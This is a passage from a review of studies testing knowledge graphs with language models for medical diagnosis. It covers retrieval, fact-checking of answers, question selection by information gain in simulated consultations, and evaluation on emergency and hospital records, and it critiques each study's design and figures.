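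A model that always followed such a vote would have an L1 accuracy near 75 or 80%. That would be a big improvement for Mixtral, which started at 60%, but a decline for GPT-3.5-turbo, which started at 83%. The scores fit this fairly well. Without the graph, GPT-3.5-turbo put 26% of patients in the right category but the wrong subcategory. With the graph, that share fell to 2%, but the share in the wrong category rose from 17% to 29%. It seems to have followed the vote even when it was wrong. Llama-3.1 70B and GPT-4o started even higher and lost no accuracy, so they were probably better at overruling a wrong vote.

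Following the vote can't fully explain the results, since GPT-3.5-turbo scored slightly lower than it would have by always following it. Zhao and colleagues could settle this by reporting how often the vote was right and how each model did when the vote was wrong.

### Retrieval with newer models

All seven of these models are now old. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* found that GPT-5, without a graph, beat GPT-4o by 22 points on DiagnosisArena, a test of diagnostic reasoning. No published study seems to have tested a diagnostic knowledge graph with the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from older models, retrieval of ordinary text, or exam questions.

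*When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, the most recent large model in this evidence, on clinical questions about rare cases that guidelines don't cover. Retrieved case reports helped the models that cope well with long prompts, and GPT-5.2 and o4-mini did best, at up to about 82%. Given five retrieved reports, GPT-5.2 beat specialised medical models that received the correct report directly. So a strong model can still gain when the question depends on something it is unlikely to have learned. This result doesn't show whether it would also gain from a fact it has almost certainly learned, such as that sitting eases stenosis.

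Zhang and colleagues compared five models on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, with their MedKGent graph, with an older graph called SemMedDB, and with no retrieval. Every model did better with either graph than without one, and best with MedKGent. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the largest gain was 8.4 points, for GPT-3.5-turbo. Three of the seven sets ask for a diagnosis from a list of similar options, and among these the gains were largest on the set with the most similar options.

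This is encouraging for graphs, but the newest of the five models dates from around the same time as GPT-4o. Two of the other sets, PubMedQA and BioASQ, contain questions based on PubMed papers. MedKGent also comes from PubMed, so it may contain facts from the same papers as some of the questions.

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result from retrieving text. Five open models were given the five best-matching documents from each of four collections, including PubMed and medical textbooks. On multiple-choice questions, the three small models lost between 2 and 7 points on average compared with no retrieval. Of the two large models, Qwen-2.5 72B lost about a point, and Llama-3.1 70B's results ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of half a point. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of documents or search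 method.

These results conflict less than they seem, because a few facts from a graph are much shorter than five documents. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions by Discrimination*, tested whether the form of the evidence matters. Their program picks out the key findings in an exam question and searches a textbook for passages that mention both a finding and one of the answer options. GPT-5 mini then condenses the passages into a short note on what would favour each option over the others, and a different model answers the question. The notes resemble the contrasts that a diagnostic knowledge graph should hold.

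| Material added to the prompt | Average length | Accuracy on MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 71.6% |
| Textbook passages | 677 words | 66.4% |
| Notes on what separates the options | 109 words | 75.5% |

These are averages over five open models, all of which reasoned step by step. The same textbook passages lowered accuracy when pasted in whole but raised it after GPT-5 mini reduced them to notes on differences. For Llama-3 70B, the most accurate of the five, the notes added 2.4 points on MedQA and only 0.2 and 1.0 on two other question sets. For Llama-3 8B, they added 2.0, 3.5 and 10.7 points on the same three sets.

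The notes may also give away part of the answer. GPT-5 mini wrote them from the key findings, the question and the options, which are often enough to identify the right option. Models given only these notes, without the patient's description, chose correctly 41% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues rightly argue that this is too low for the notes to be simply an answer key, but some of the gain could still come from passing a stronger model's conclusions to a weaker one. Giving GPT-5 mini its own notes would better test whether contrasts help a strong model.

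A study of rheumatology cases, *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*, also found that small models gained most consistently from retrieval. Larger models scored higher without it and gained less. I expect the same of diagnostic graphs, but this is a guess because there is so little evidence on current models.

### Answers that cite their evidence and are still wrong

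In *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs*, Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) measured whether well-cited answers are more often correct. They found no sign that they are, though the experiment was small and rather artificial.

They started with blood counts from five patients for each of 103 diseases. For each disease, they calculated how ten blood values rise and fall together, and used a set of equations to turn those correlations into 30 simulated time courses. A neural network classifier learned to recognise the disease from the time course and identified it correctly in about 94% of new simulated cases.

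A program then described each time course in words and searched 19 descriptions of typical blood-count patterns, which the team had drawn from British clinical guidance. GPT-4o-mini received the three closest descriptions and the classifier's three most likely diseases. It had to write a differential diagnosis citing only those descriptions.

Of 100 answers, 96 were in a usable format. GPT-4o-mini cited retrieved evidence in 97.9% of these but mentioned the true diagnosis anywhere in only 71.9%. GPT-4o then graded the answers from 1 to 5:

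| | Classifier right (88 cases) | Classifier wrong (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability of the diagnosis | 4.15 | 3.13 |
| Clinical plausibility | 3.85 | 3.25 |
| Grounding in the evidence | 3.60 | 3.63 |

The diagnoses were worse when the classifier was wrong, but the grounding scores were nearly the same. The classifier was wrong in only eight cases, and the confidence interval for the difference in grounding runs from −0.46 to 0.42, so a moderate difference is still possible. A single language model gave all the grades, and no clinician checked them.

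More worryingly, the classifier's first choice was right in 88 cases in the same data, but GPT-4o-mini mentioned the true disease in only 69. So in at least 19 cases, the prompt listed the right diagnosis first and the answer left it out, unless the count missed some differently worded names. Feto and colleagues say the main cause was retrieved text that supported another disease. There were only 19 descriptions for 103 diseases, so the closest description often had to be about the wrong one.

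### A graph scorer that rarely finds the disease

*NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) compared a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, with two programs that rank diseases directly from a graph, on 500 published reports of unusual patients. The model read each report and listed five diagnoses. The programs searched thousands of diseases for those whose listed symptoms best matched the patient's. One program used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalogue of symptoms and signs, with a linked catalogue of diseases. The other used PrimeKG.

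A diagnosis counted as right if an embedding model scored its name as similar enough to the reference. By this measure, the language model's five diagnoses included the right one in 75.2% of cases, compared with 5.0% for the phenotype scorer and 4.0% for the PrimeKG scorer. The language model's list contained an exact match in only 6.6% of cases, and in 208 of the 500 cases the matching name did not overlap adequately in wording with the reference. Some of these will be true synonyms and others only related diseases, so the real accuracy is between 6.6% and 75.2%. The graph scorers did far worse on every measure.

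Singh blames sparse annotation, which means that the graph lists too few of each disease's symptoms. The scoring formula shows why this matters:

score = ½ × (shared symptoms ÷ patient's symptoms) + ½ × (shared symptoms ÷ all symptoms on either list)

Suppose a patient has five symptoms, and the graph's entry for the true disease lists only one symptom, which is among the five. The true disease scores ½ × 1/5 + ½ × 1/5 = 0.20. A wrong disease with 20 listed symptoms, four of which the patient has, scores ½ × 4/5 + ½ × 4/21 ≈ 0.50. The wrong disease scores higher because its entry is more complete. PrimeKG has no symptom entries for many common illnesses, such as bronchitis.

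Mismatched vocabulary makes this worse. In one report, a scan showed abnormal uptake in the spleen, but the program didn't record an enlarged spleen because the report never used the expected term. The program also matched some denied symptoms to their opposites. It recorded "denies coughing up blood" as coughing up blood, and "denies pain" as insensitivity to pain, a rare disorder. Singh found 26 such reversals.

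Sparse annotation probably isn't the full explanation. Singh also tested 250 cases whose diagnosis appears in a graph under exactly the same name, and each scorer still found the diagnosis in only 8.0% of them. He didn't add the missing symptoms or try other formulas, so it's unclear how much of the failure came from missing symptoms in the graph, faulty symptom extraction or a poor formula. GraphDx got much better results with similar arithmetic, but its graph was written for diagnosis.

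### Four kinds of failure

The errors in these studies fall into four groups, which call for different repairs.

| Failure | What happens | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The graph lacks the fact that would settle the case | PrimeKG lists no symptoms for bronchitis | Add facts |
| Wrong retrieval | The graph has the fact, but the search returns something else | A denied symptom matches the symptom itself | Improve the matching |
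| Ignored fact | The right fact reaches the prompt, but the answer doesn't reflect it | Qwen-2.5 72B gains nothing from relevant papers | Change the model or the prompt |
| Overridden answer | The model would have been right without the retrieved material | GPT-4o-mini drops the classifier's correct diagnosis | Show the doctor both answers |

A disease entirely absent from the graph is an extreme case of missing facts. A wrong vote in MedRAG is a retrieval failure, and it becomes an override if the model would have chosen correctly without it.

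Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether models ignore facts in the prompt. They chose 100 research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, for which every search method had found papers that a language model judged sufficient to give the answer. Llama-3.1 70B scored 41% without the papers and 66% with them. Qwen-2.5 72B went from 38% to 35%, so the papers did not help it. When the team mixed in 20 unrelated documents, Llama-3.1 70B fell to 26%, below its score without any papers. A graph that returns a few relevant facts adds much less irrelevant text, but MedRAG also adds whole patient records to the prompt.

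Overridden answers deserve the most attention because they are errors the model alone wouldn't have made. Average accuracy hides them. GPT-4o-mini's net gain of two patients in MedRAG could mean that the graph corrected two wrong answers and changed no right ones, or that it corrected ten and made eight right answers wrong. The second result would be much harder to defend, since the graph would have caused eight misdiagnoses.

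Researchers could separate the four failures by running each case three times: with no retrieved facts, with the facts the search found, and with correct facts chosen by a specialist. If the specialist's facts don't help, the model is ignoring them. If they help but the search's facts don't, the graph or the search is at fault, and checking the graph will show which. An answer that is right with no facts but wrong with the search's facts is an override.

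### Checking answers after the model has written them

A graph can also serve as a check on a finished answer, which avoids distracting the model while it reasons. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, built a checker called FAITH that works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the answer into simple claims, such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis" (a disease of widened airways).
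2. The program matches both concepts in each claim to UMLS.
3. It finds the shortest path between them in the graph.
4. It scores each claim from its path and averages the scores.

A claim scores well if the path is short and its relations resemble the relation in the claim. Paths through very general concepts count for less, because almost anything can be linked to a concept like "disease".

Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions, and FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with their ratings, higher than those of any other automatic method tested. FAITH was less reliable at finding the worst claim in an answer, with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59 against the clinicians' choices. The clinicians' choice was among its five lowest-scoring claims in 83.6% of cases, so FAITH may be more useful for selecting claims for a doctor to check than for making the final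 judgement. In a separate test, the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers to exam questions rose when the lowest-scoring answers were withheld.

FAITH can't check a claim if either of its concepts is missing from the graph, and it leaves such claims out of the score. An answer could therefore score well because its most doubtful claim wasn't counted. Randomly deleting concepts from the graph, or adding false links, also made the scores worse.

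A more basic problem for misdiagnosis is that FAITH checks whether general medical statements are true, not whether they apply to the patient. If a model tells the 74-year-old woman with stenosis that she has sciatica, and adds that sciatica causes pain down the back of the leg, the statement about sciatica should pass because it is correct, even though the diagnosis is wrong.

Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLLMed*, do compare the reasoning with the case. They had GPT-5-mini answer 530 diagnostic exam questions and set out its reasoning as steps from one medical concept to the next. Their program looks for three faults:

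- A missing error is the omission of a concept that leads to the correct diagnosis in the graph but not to the model's wrong one. Overlooking relief from sitting could be an example for the woman with stenosis.
- A relation error is a step between two concepts that no path in the graph connects.
- A branch error is a step that the graph supports but that leads to a concept from which the correct diagnosis is out of reach.

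The program needs the correct diagnosis to find the missing and branch errors, so it can help developers study past mistakes but can't warn a doctor about a new one. A gap in the graph can also make a sound step look like a relation error.

*CuraView* (2026) checks generated text against a graph of evidence about the individual patient. This could catch an invented fever or an overlooked test result that is in the record. It would not catch a wrong diagnosis that fits everything in the record, which can happen when nobody has asked the patient the question that would distinguish two diseases.

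## Simulated consultations in which the graph chooses the questions

Language models are still poor at picking, from hundreds of possible questions, the one that separates two diseases. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A language model playing the doctor starts with the patient's age, sex and complaint, then has up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient or request tests. Seven models reached a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 55% to 84% of cases when they received the whole case at once. When they had to ask for the findings, each model's score fell by 25 to 37 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna's fell from 83.9% to 47.4%.

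Better questions recover part of the lost accuracy. Ravenda and colleagues gave every model the transcripts of the most successful questioner, GLM 5.3 Flash, and asked for a diagnosis. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 48.0% and GPT-6 Luna's from 47.4% to 56.3%. The transcripts included GLM's written readings of scans and other images, so some of the gain may come from those readings. None of the models had a graph, but the results suggest that a graph could help if it led to better questions.

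### Two rules for picking the next question

MedRAG's rule uses only the number of links in its graph. After the vote has selected a subcategory, the program scores each record finding attached to the diseases there:

σ(*f*) = (*n* − 1) / deg(*f*)

Here *n* is the number of record findings in the graph and deg(*f*) is the number of links that finding *f* has. A finding linked to one disease scores higher than a finding linked to fifteen, and the highest-scoring findings become follow-up questions. Zhao and colleagues give "pain worsens while walking" as a distinctive finding and "pain located in the lumbar region" as a common one.

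The other rule comes from information theory. It measures how uncertain the diagnosis is now and how uncertain it is likely to be after the patient answers. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MedKGI*, use it to choose symptoms from a graph. Uncertainty is the entropy *H* of the candidate diseases *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on:

*H*(*D*) = −Σ *P*(*Dᵢ*) log₂ *P*(*Dᵢ*)

The information gain of asking about symptom *s* is the expected fall in entropy:

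IG(*s*) = *H*(*D*) − [*P*(yes) × *H*(*D* | yes) + *P*(no) × *H*(*D* | no)]

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Two equally likely diseases have an entropy of one bit, so a question that always showed which one the patient had would have an information gain of one bit.

Suppose stenosis and sciatica are equally likely for the 74-year-old woman, and sitting eases the pain of 90% of people with stenosis and 20% of people with sciatica. She will answer "yes" with a probability of 55%, which would raise the probability of stenosis to 82% and leave 0.68 bits of uncertainty. A "no" would lower it to 11% and leave 0.50 bits. The gain is therefore:

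1 − (0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50) ≈ 0.40 bits

The table compares this with two other questions. The probabilities and the numbers of links are invented, and the graph has 301 record findings.

| Question | "Yes" in stenosis | "Yes" in sciatica | Information gain | Links in graph | MedRAG's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does sitting ease the pain? | 90% | 20% | 0.40 bits | 2 | 150 |
| Does your lower back hurt? | 90% | 85% | 0.004 bits | 15 | 20 |
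| Does gardening bring on the pain? | 2% | 0% | 0.01 bits | 1 | 300 |

Both rules rank sitting much higher than back pain, but MedRAG's rule puts gardening first. Gardening is linked to only one disease, perhaps because a single patient happened to mention it, and the score does not depend on how rarely anyone would say "yes". This is a risk in a graph built from about 17 patients per diagnosis, where many findings will have only one link by chance.

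Information gain is the better rule if the probabilities are right. Kesmen and colleagues used simulated patients with respiratory diseases to compare GPT-5.6 with a decision tree that always chooses the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Among patients with one disease, the tree gained 0.42 bits per question and GPT-5.6 gained 0.27. They ran GPT-5.6 with its reasoning switched off, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The tree also relied on the frequency of each finding in 8,000 patients made by the same generator, and nobody has equivalent data for the patients of an ordinary clinic.

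A model can ask good questions and still misinterpret the answers. When Kesmen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 the answers that the tree had collected, it was still less accurate than the tree. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), whose tests include the game Twenty Questions, similarly found that models whose questions were about equally informative differed a lot in final accuracy. The models narrowed the candidates well but were poor at separating the last few. A graph of differences between similar diseases ought to be most useful for separating those last few.

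### When the length of a list stands in for a probability

MedKGI takes its facts from PrimeKG, which doesn't record how often a disease causes a symptom. Wang and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption. If the graph lists ten symptoms for a disease, each gets a probability of 1/10, and if it lists two, each gets 1/2:

*P*(*s* | *Dᵢ*) = 1 / (number of symptoms listed for *Dᵢ*)

These probabilities depend on how many symptoms someone listed in the entry, not on how many patients have the symptom. Suppose the entry for stenosis lists ten symptoms, including leg pain and relief from sitting, and the entry for sciatica lists two, including leg pain. Leg pain then gets a probability of 10% in stenosis and 50% in sciatica, although almost everyone with either disease has it. Relief from sitting gets 10% in stenosis and, if unlisted symptoms count as impossible, 0% in sciatica.

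The formula now gives leg pain a gain of 0.15 bits and relief from sitting only 0.05, so the program would ask about leg pain first. When the woman said "yes", the probability of sciatica would rise from 50% to 83%. Listing more symptoms for stenosis would make this worse, because each extra symptom lowers the probability of the others. Short entries must be common in the graph, since Wang and colleagues count 11,072 links between diseases and symptoms for 17,080 diseases, an average of less than one per disease.

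The starting probabilities are also questionable. MedKGI bases them on how close in meaning the patient's confirmed symptoms are to each disease's name, not on how common the disease is. It then updates them using the same symptoms, so it counts that evidence twice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the equal probabilities and the assumption that symptoms are independent may lead to poor questions.

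### MedKGI's results

In MedKGI, the language model proposes possible diseases at each turn. The program finds them in the graph, scores the linked symptoms and passes the highest-scoring ones back to the language model, which writes the question. A structured record stores what the patient has confirmed or denied. The consultation ends after 20 questions, or earlier if the list of diseases stops changing and the system can find no symptom that might refute it.

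Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated patients based on American exam questions (MedQA), Chinese exam questions (CMB) and image puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The version without a graph is AgentClinic, the simulation they adapted. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of rounds in brackets.

| Cases and language model | MedKGI | AgentClinic | Best other system |
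|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen3-8B | 69.8% (9.1) | 59.4% (11.3) | 61.3% (13.8) |
| MedQA, Llama-3.1 8B | 53.8% (10.2) | 50.0% (10.4) | 52.8% (12.9) |
| CMB, Qwen3-8B | 68.2% (9.1) | 58.3% (10.0) | 66.2% (18.3) |
| CMB, Llama-3.1 8B | 60.3% (9.7) | 59.6% (11.2) | 60.9% (15.0) |
| NEJM, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% (10.5) | 54.6% (13.3) | 70.7% (17.9) |

MedKGI had the shortest consultations in every row. Its lead in accuracy over AgentClinic depends on the language model. The reported percentages are consistent with totals of 106 MedQA cases and 151 CMB cases. On those totals, MedKGI got 11 more MedQA cases and 15 more CMB cases right than AgentClinic with Qwen, but only four more and one more with Llama. Even the 11-case lead could be due to chance if the two systems' results are treated as separate samples, since the plausible difference then ranges from 2 percentage points in AgentClinic's favour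 to 23 in MedKGI's.

The ablations, on MedQA with Qwen3-8B, produced much larger differences:

| Set-up | Accuracy | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full MedKGI | 69.8% | 9.1 |
| Without the structured record | 57.6% | 12.1 |
| Symptoms chosen by their number of links | 47.2% | 17.5 |
| Without the graph | 44.3% | 13.4 |
| Symptoms chosen at random | 31.1% | 19.3 |

Removing the graph lowered MedKGI's score by 25 points, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that the graph is critical. But the version without a graph did far worse than plain AgentClinic, which also has no graph and scored 59.4%, presumably because the rest of MedKGI works badly without the graph. AgentClinic is the fairer comparison, and the full MedKGI system scored about 10 points higher than it did.

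Choosing symptoms at random used nearly all 20 rounds and was less accurate than having no graph, so irrelevant questions make the diagnosis worse. Choosing them by information gain did much better, even with crude probabilities. It probably works because a symptom linked to only some of the candidate diagnoses tends to score well, while one linked to all of them tends to score badly unless their symptom lists differ greatly in length.

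The simulated patients in these tests are coherent and cooperative. Chouayfati and colleagues point out that real patients can be vague, forgetful or resistant. Real patients also may not know which details matter. Wang and colleagues list this difference as a limitation and mention patients who underreport symptoms they find shameful.

### Hiding findings and giving them back

Zhao and colleagues tested MedRAG's questions on the chronic pain patients from Singapore without simulating a conversation. They ranked the findings in each patient's record by the score σ and removed some or all of them, starting with the highest. MedRAG then generated follow-up questions. If a question was about a removed finding, the researchers restored it to the record and MedRAG made a new diagnosis.

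| Share of findings hidden | Right disease (L3) | Number of patients that fits |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.83% | 28 of 53 |
| Two-thirds | 55.10% | 27 of 49 |
| One-third | 61.22% | 30 of 49 |
| None | 66.04% | 35 of 53 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the questions are highly effective, but the number of correct diagnoses rises by only seven from the table's top row to its bottom row, which is MedRAG's ordinary score on complete records. The table therefore shows that MedRAG does better with more information, but not how many questions it took to recover the findings or how often the questions failed to recover them.

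The design also favours MedRAG, because the same score was used to hide findings and to pick the questions, so the questions tend to target what was hidden. A fairer test would hide findings at random, or have a doctor choose them, and compare MedRAG's questions with those of the same language model without the graph.

Every hidden finding was also one that a doctor had already asked about and written down, so the test can't show whether MedRAG would have uncovered a finding that the doctor had overlooked. Uncovering such a finding is how a good question would prevent a misdiagnosis. A real patient might also misunderstand the question, forget the answer or truthfully say "no", none of which can happen when a program restores a sentence from a file.

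The top row is also surprising, because MedRAG still named the right disease for 28 patients with all the ranked findings hidden. The same language model got 23 right with the full record and similar past patients but no graph. Either MedRAG needs very little information about a patient, or the text still contained useful clues after "all" the findings were hidden.

### Vague patients from an emergency department

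Won and colleagues made the patients harder to question. They built profiles from emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymised hospital records, and had a language model play each patient. The patients vary in personality, memory, confusion and command of English. They are vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like and when it began, so one might open with "my belly feels weird".

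Three physicians compared the simulated patients' vague replies with those of an earlier version that gave more detail. They judged the vague replies more realistic in 46.3% of comparisons and the detailed ones more realistic in 24.4%, and called the rest a tie, although they often disagreed. In a separate check of 265 replies, fewer than 1% contradicted the patient's profile.

The instructions tell the simulated patient to be unaware of what makes a symptom better or worse and to answer with phrases like "I'm not sure". A simulated woman with stenosis could therefore have trouble reporting that sitting eases her pain, however well the system asked. Some real patients are this vague, but many would know, or could find out by sitting down.

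The "hypothesis generator" is the trained model that picks the two most likely diseases from the graph's 338 as starting points for the search. A second language model reads the retrieved facts and either asks a question or lists up to four diagnoses. Its prompt tells it to choose the unasked symptom or risk factor that best separates the diseases, but the choice isn't calculated with a formula.

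The test used 275 patients, of whom 23 had two diseases. Recall is the share of a patient's recorded diseases that appear as the system's first diagnosis, or among its first four, averaged over patients. The highest possible recall for the first diagnosis is 0.958, because a single diagnosis can match only one of a patient's two diseases.

| GPT-4.1-mini with | Recall, first diagnosis | Recall, first four | Average turns |
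|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0.142 | 0.218 | 7.5 |
| Graph | 0.218 | 0.343 | 15.3 |
| Graph and hypothesis generator | 0.243 | 0.383 | 14.1 |

The graph raised first-diagnosis recall by about half, from 0.142 to 0.218, and the difference is probably too large to be due to chance. The further rise to 0.243 amounts to only about seven patients and could easily be due to chance. Even in the best result, the first diagnosis was wrong for about three patients in four.

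Consultations also became about twice as long with the graph. Efficiency improved only when the hypothesis generator was added to the graph version, although Won and colleagues describe the result as more efficient. Some of the gain may come from asking more questions. The paper doesn't include a comparison in which GPT-4.1-mini asks 15 questions without the graph, which would have tested this.

Some of the gain may also come from wording, as with MedRAG. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it exactly matched the name on file, and the prompt included an instruction to choose diagnoses from the retrieved part of the graph, where names follow the vocabulary used in scoring.

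A small model, Qwen-2.5 7B, did best overall after training on simulated consultations. With the same graph and hypothesis generator, its first-diagnosis recall rose from 0.173 before training to 0.250 after, and its average number of turns fell from 12.4 to 6.9. GPT-4o-mini played the doctor in the training consultations and had hidden access to each diagnosis, so its questions were probably much better targeted than usual. The training patients also came from the same database as the test patients.

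In 162 of the 275 cases, none of this model's four diagnoses was right. Won and colleagues sorted these errors by hand:

- In 40 cases, the patient's description was vague or misleading. One patient with appendicitis put the pain in the upper part of the stomach, and the system suggested gallbladder disease.
- In 33 cases, the system confused an acute disease with a chronic one, such as pneumonia with asthma.
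- In 28 cases, the answer was at the wrong level of detail or had a slightly different name, such as "heart failure" for "congestive heart failure".
- In 21 cases, an older patient had untypical symptoms. One was confused and had fallen, which the system took for a brief stroke. The diagnosis on file was a urinary tract infection.

The remaining 40 cases had various other causes. If all 28 errors of naming and detail counted as correct, recall for the first four diagnoses would rise from 0.418 to about 0.52. Missing the urinary tract infection is a more serious error, because an older patient treated for a stroke could go without antibiotics.

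### Warning signs that nobody asked about

Four physicians also tried the system. Each played five of the patients, then rated the questions from 1 to 5. The questions averaged 4.25 for resembling a real doctor's, 3.5 for being necessary to the diagnosis and 3.45 for following a logical order. The physicians didn't rate any other system, so the scores can't show whether the graph improved the questions.

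The physicians' comments are more useful than the scores. One physician wanted more thorough questions about warning signs of cancer, such as weight loss and certain patterns of bleeding. Another thought the system should give more weight to past illnesses, such as heart trouble. Two other physicians read ten complete consultations and found the questions only partly appropriate. The questions missed vital signs, warning signs and checks on severity, and in one case the system "settled on anorexia nervosa too quickly". These two physicians thought the system was suitable for a first impression but not for a definite diagnosis.

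A rule that maximises information gain wouldn't fix this, because it treats every disease as equally important. A doctor seeing someone with back pain should ask about new bladder problems, which can mean that something is crushing the nerves at the base of the spine. Suppose 1% of patients with back pain have this emergency, and bladder problems affect 80% of those who do and 2% of those who don't. Asking about them gains only 0.04 bits about whether the patient has the emergency, a tenth of the gain from asking about sitting. A system that asks the most informative questions first could finish without asking about the bladder, and the patient could be left incontinent or paralysed.

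*Linking Knowledge to Care* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes KG-Followup, a system that reads a patient's message and has a language model name the most harmless and the most serious diseases that could explain it. The system then finds short paths in a medical graph from the patient's symptoms to each disease, and the language model writes questions about the concepts on these paths to help rule diseases out. For a man with stomach pain and wind, one path ran through "diarrheal disease" and prompted a question about diarrhoea, which the model's first set of questions had not mentioned by name.

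Sun and colleagues scored the questions by recall, the share of reference questions that the system also asked. A language model judged which questions matched. On 1,248 medical conversations, Claude Sonnet covered 64% of the reference questions with 20 questions of its own. KG-Followup covered 72% with the same number, and 77% when the prompt also included examples of difficult cases.

The graph accounts for only part of this, since KG-Followup also prompts the model in several ways that don't use a graph. In an ablation with a smaller model, Claude Haiku, questions aimed at ruling out diseases covered 72% of a second reference set. Adding the graph's paths raised coverage to 75%, but also increased the number of questions from 26 to 34. Asking more questions improves recall by itself, and the score has no penalty for unnecessary ones. On that set, the final system asks 40 questions per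 patient, while the experts' lists average about nine.

The system produces all its questions at once. Nobody answers them and no diagnosis follows, so the experiment can't show whether the extra questions would have changed a diagnosis. It does show that a graph can lead a model to add some questions that experts consider relevant.

### Diseases outside the graph

The main test excluded the roughly 26% of emergency patients whose disease was missing from the textbook graph. When Won and colleagues included these patients in their real proportion, recall for the first four diagnoses fell from 0.418 to 0.308, because no question can lead the system to a disease that isn't in its graph.

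When patients have a disease that is missing from the graph, the system usually doesn't suggest a closely related one either. Many of the missing diseases have a close relative in the graph. For example, the graph lacks blood clots in a deep vein but includes pulmonary embolism, in which a clot has reached the lungs. The hypothesis generator put the nearest relative among its top four for only 13% of these patients.

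Won and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds the label "Other" to the list of possible answers and trains the system to use it when the patient's disease isn't in the graph. The other expands the graph to 528 diseases. The table converts their results into approximate numbers for 1,000 emergency patients, 262 of whom have a disease outside the original graph.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Original graph | With "Other" label | Expanded graph |
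|---|---|---|---|
| Right disease named first | 184 | 90 | 174 |
| Right disease among the first four | 308 | 231 | 357 |
| Correctly labelled "Other" first | 0 | 190 | 0 |
| "Other" correctly among the first four | 0 | 235 | 0 |
| Average turns | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

The "Other" label catches most of the patients whose disease is missing. A doctor who sees it knows to look further, which is much safer than a confident wrong name. But the label also halves the number of patients whose disease the system names first. The training seems to have made the system answer "Other" for many patients whose disease it could have named. Won and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

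With the expanded graph, about 49 more patients have the right disease among the system's first four diagnoses, but slightly fewer have it ranked first. The expansion nearly doubled the number of links, from 3,935 to 7,473, so a specialist checking one per minute would need about 125 hours instead of 66. In a first attempt, a language model supplied the facts about the new diseases, and the system named only about 10% of these diseases among its first four diagnoses. Rebuilding the facts from patient records and retraining the questioning model raised this to 19.4%.

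The hypothesis generator recognised the new diseases much more often than the complete system did, placing up to 53% of them among its top four hypotheses. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore occurs later, when the second model questions the patient and decides on a diagnosis. Won and colleagues attribute the remaining failures largely to diseases that a conversation can't confirm, such as ulcerative colitis, which needs a colonoscopy, or a bloodstream infection, which needs a blood test.

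## Tests on hospital records and rare diseases

Hospital records describe real patients in their doctors' words, and they include the colonoscopies and blood tests that a simulated conversation lacks. Several teams have tested knowledge graphs on old records, but the gains are small or hard to interpret. The results for rare genetic diseases are more encouraging.

### What an old record can show

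To test a program on past records, researchers hide the recorded diagnosis, give the program the rest of the record and check whether its answer matches. This shows whether the program can handle abbreviations, gaps and patients who have several diseases at once. But researchers treat the recorded diagnosis as correct, as they did for MedRAG's chronic pain patients, so a correct answer counts as an error if the doctor misdiagnosed the patient.

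The rest of the record also depends on which disease the doctor suspected. Doctors tend to write down findings that bear on that disease and order tests to confirm it. Suppose a doctor decides early on that the 74-year-old woman with stenosis has sciatica. The doctor's notes may never mention how sitting affects her pain, and she may never get the scan that would show the narrowed canal. A program that reads these notes will probably diagnose sciatica too, and the researchers will mark that answer correct.

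A doctor's note can include the correct diagnosis, which leaves the model little to work out. For example, the assessment might read "leg pain on walking, probably stenosis, scan requested" for a patient who does have stenosis.

Researchers can reduce these problems by using only the early part of the record and an independently confirmed diagnosis. *Pheno+* describes a tool that turns clinical notes into lists of standard symptom terms. In that study, a specialist in newborn medicine made lists for 17 patients from notes written before their genetic diagnosis, and the team checked whether the lists helped another program find the gene responsible. The DR.KNOWS study used neither safeguard.

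### DR.KNOWS on two sets of hospital notes

Gao and colleagues tested DR.KNOWS, their system for ranking paths through the UMLS vocabulary, on two sets of doctors' daily progress notes. One set had 1,005 intensive care notes in which annotators had marked the active diagnoses. The other had 4,815 notes from emergency departments and wards of the University of Wisconsin health system. Nobody had annotated the Wisconsin notes, so the team used a program to extract the disease names from each doctor's plan and treated those as the reference.

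A progress note has four parts: what the patient reports, the examination and test results (including vital signs and blood tests), the doctor's assessment of what is wrong, and a plan for each problem. The language models received the patient's report and the doctor's assessment, but not the examination and test results, and had to produce the diagnoses in the plan.

About half of the reference concepts already appeared in the input for the intensive care notes, compared with more than 99% for the Wisconsin notes. A simple program that listed every medical concept in the text, without attempting a diagnosis, recovered 90% of the Wisconsin reference concepts, though only 12% of what it listed was correct. DR.KNOWS was better at picking out the active diseases from notes that already named them. It recovered 45% of the reference concepts, and 22% of what it listed was correct. Its F-score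 was 25.7, against 20.1 for the simple program.

This test also understated the effect of gaps in the graph, because Gao and colleagues counted only reference diagnoses that the graph could reach within two links of a concept in the note.

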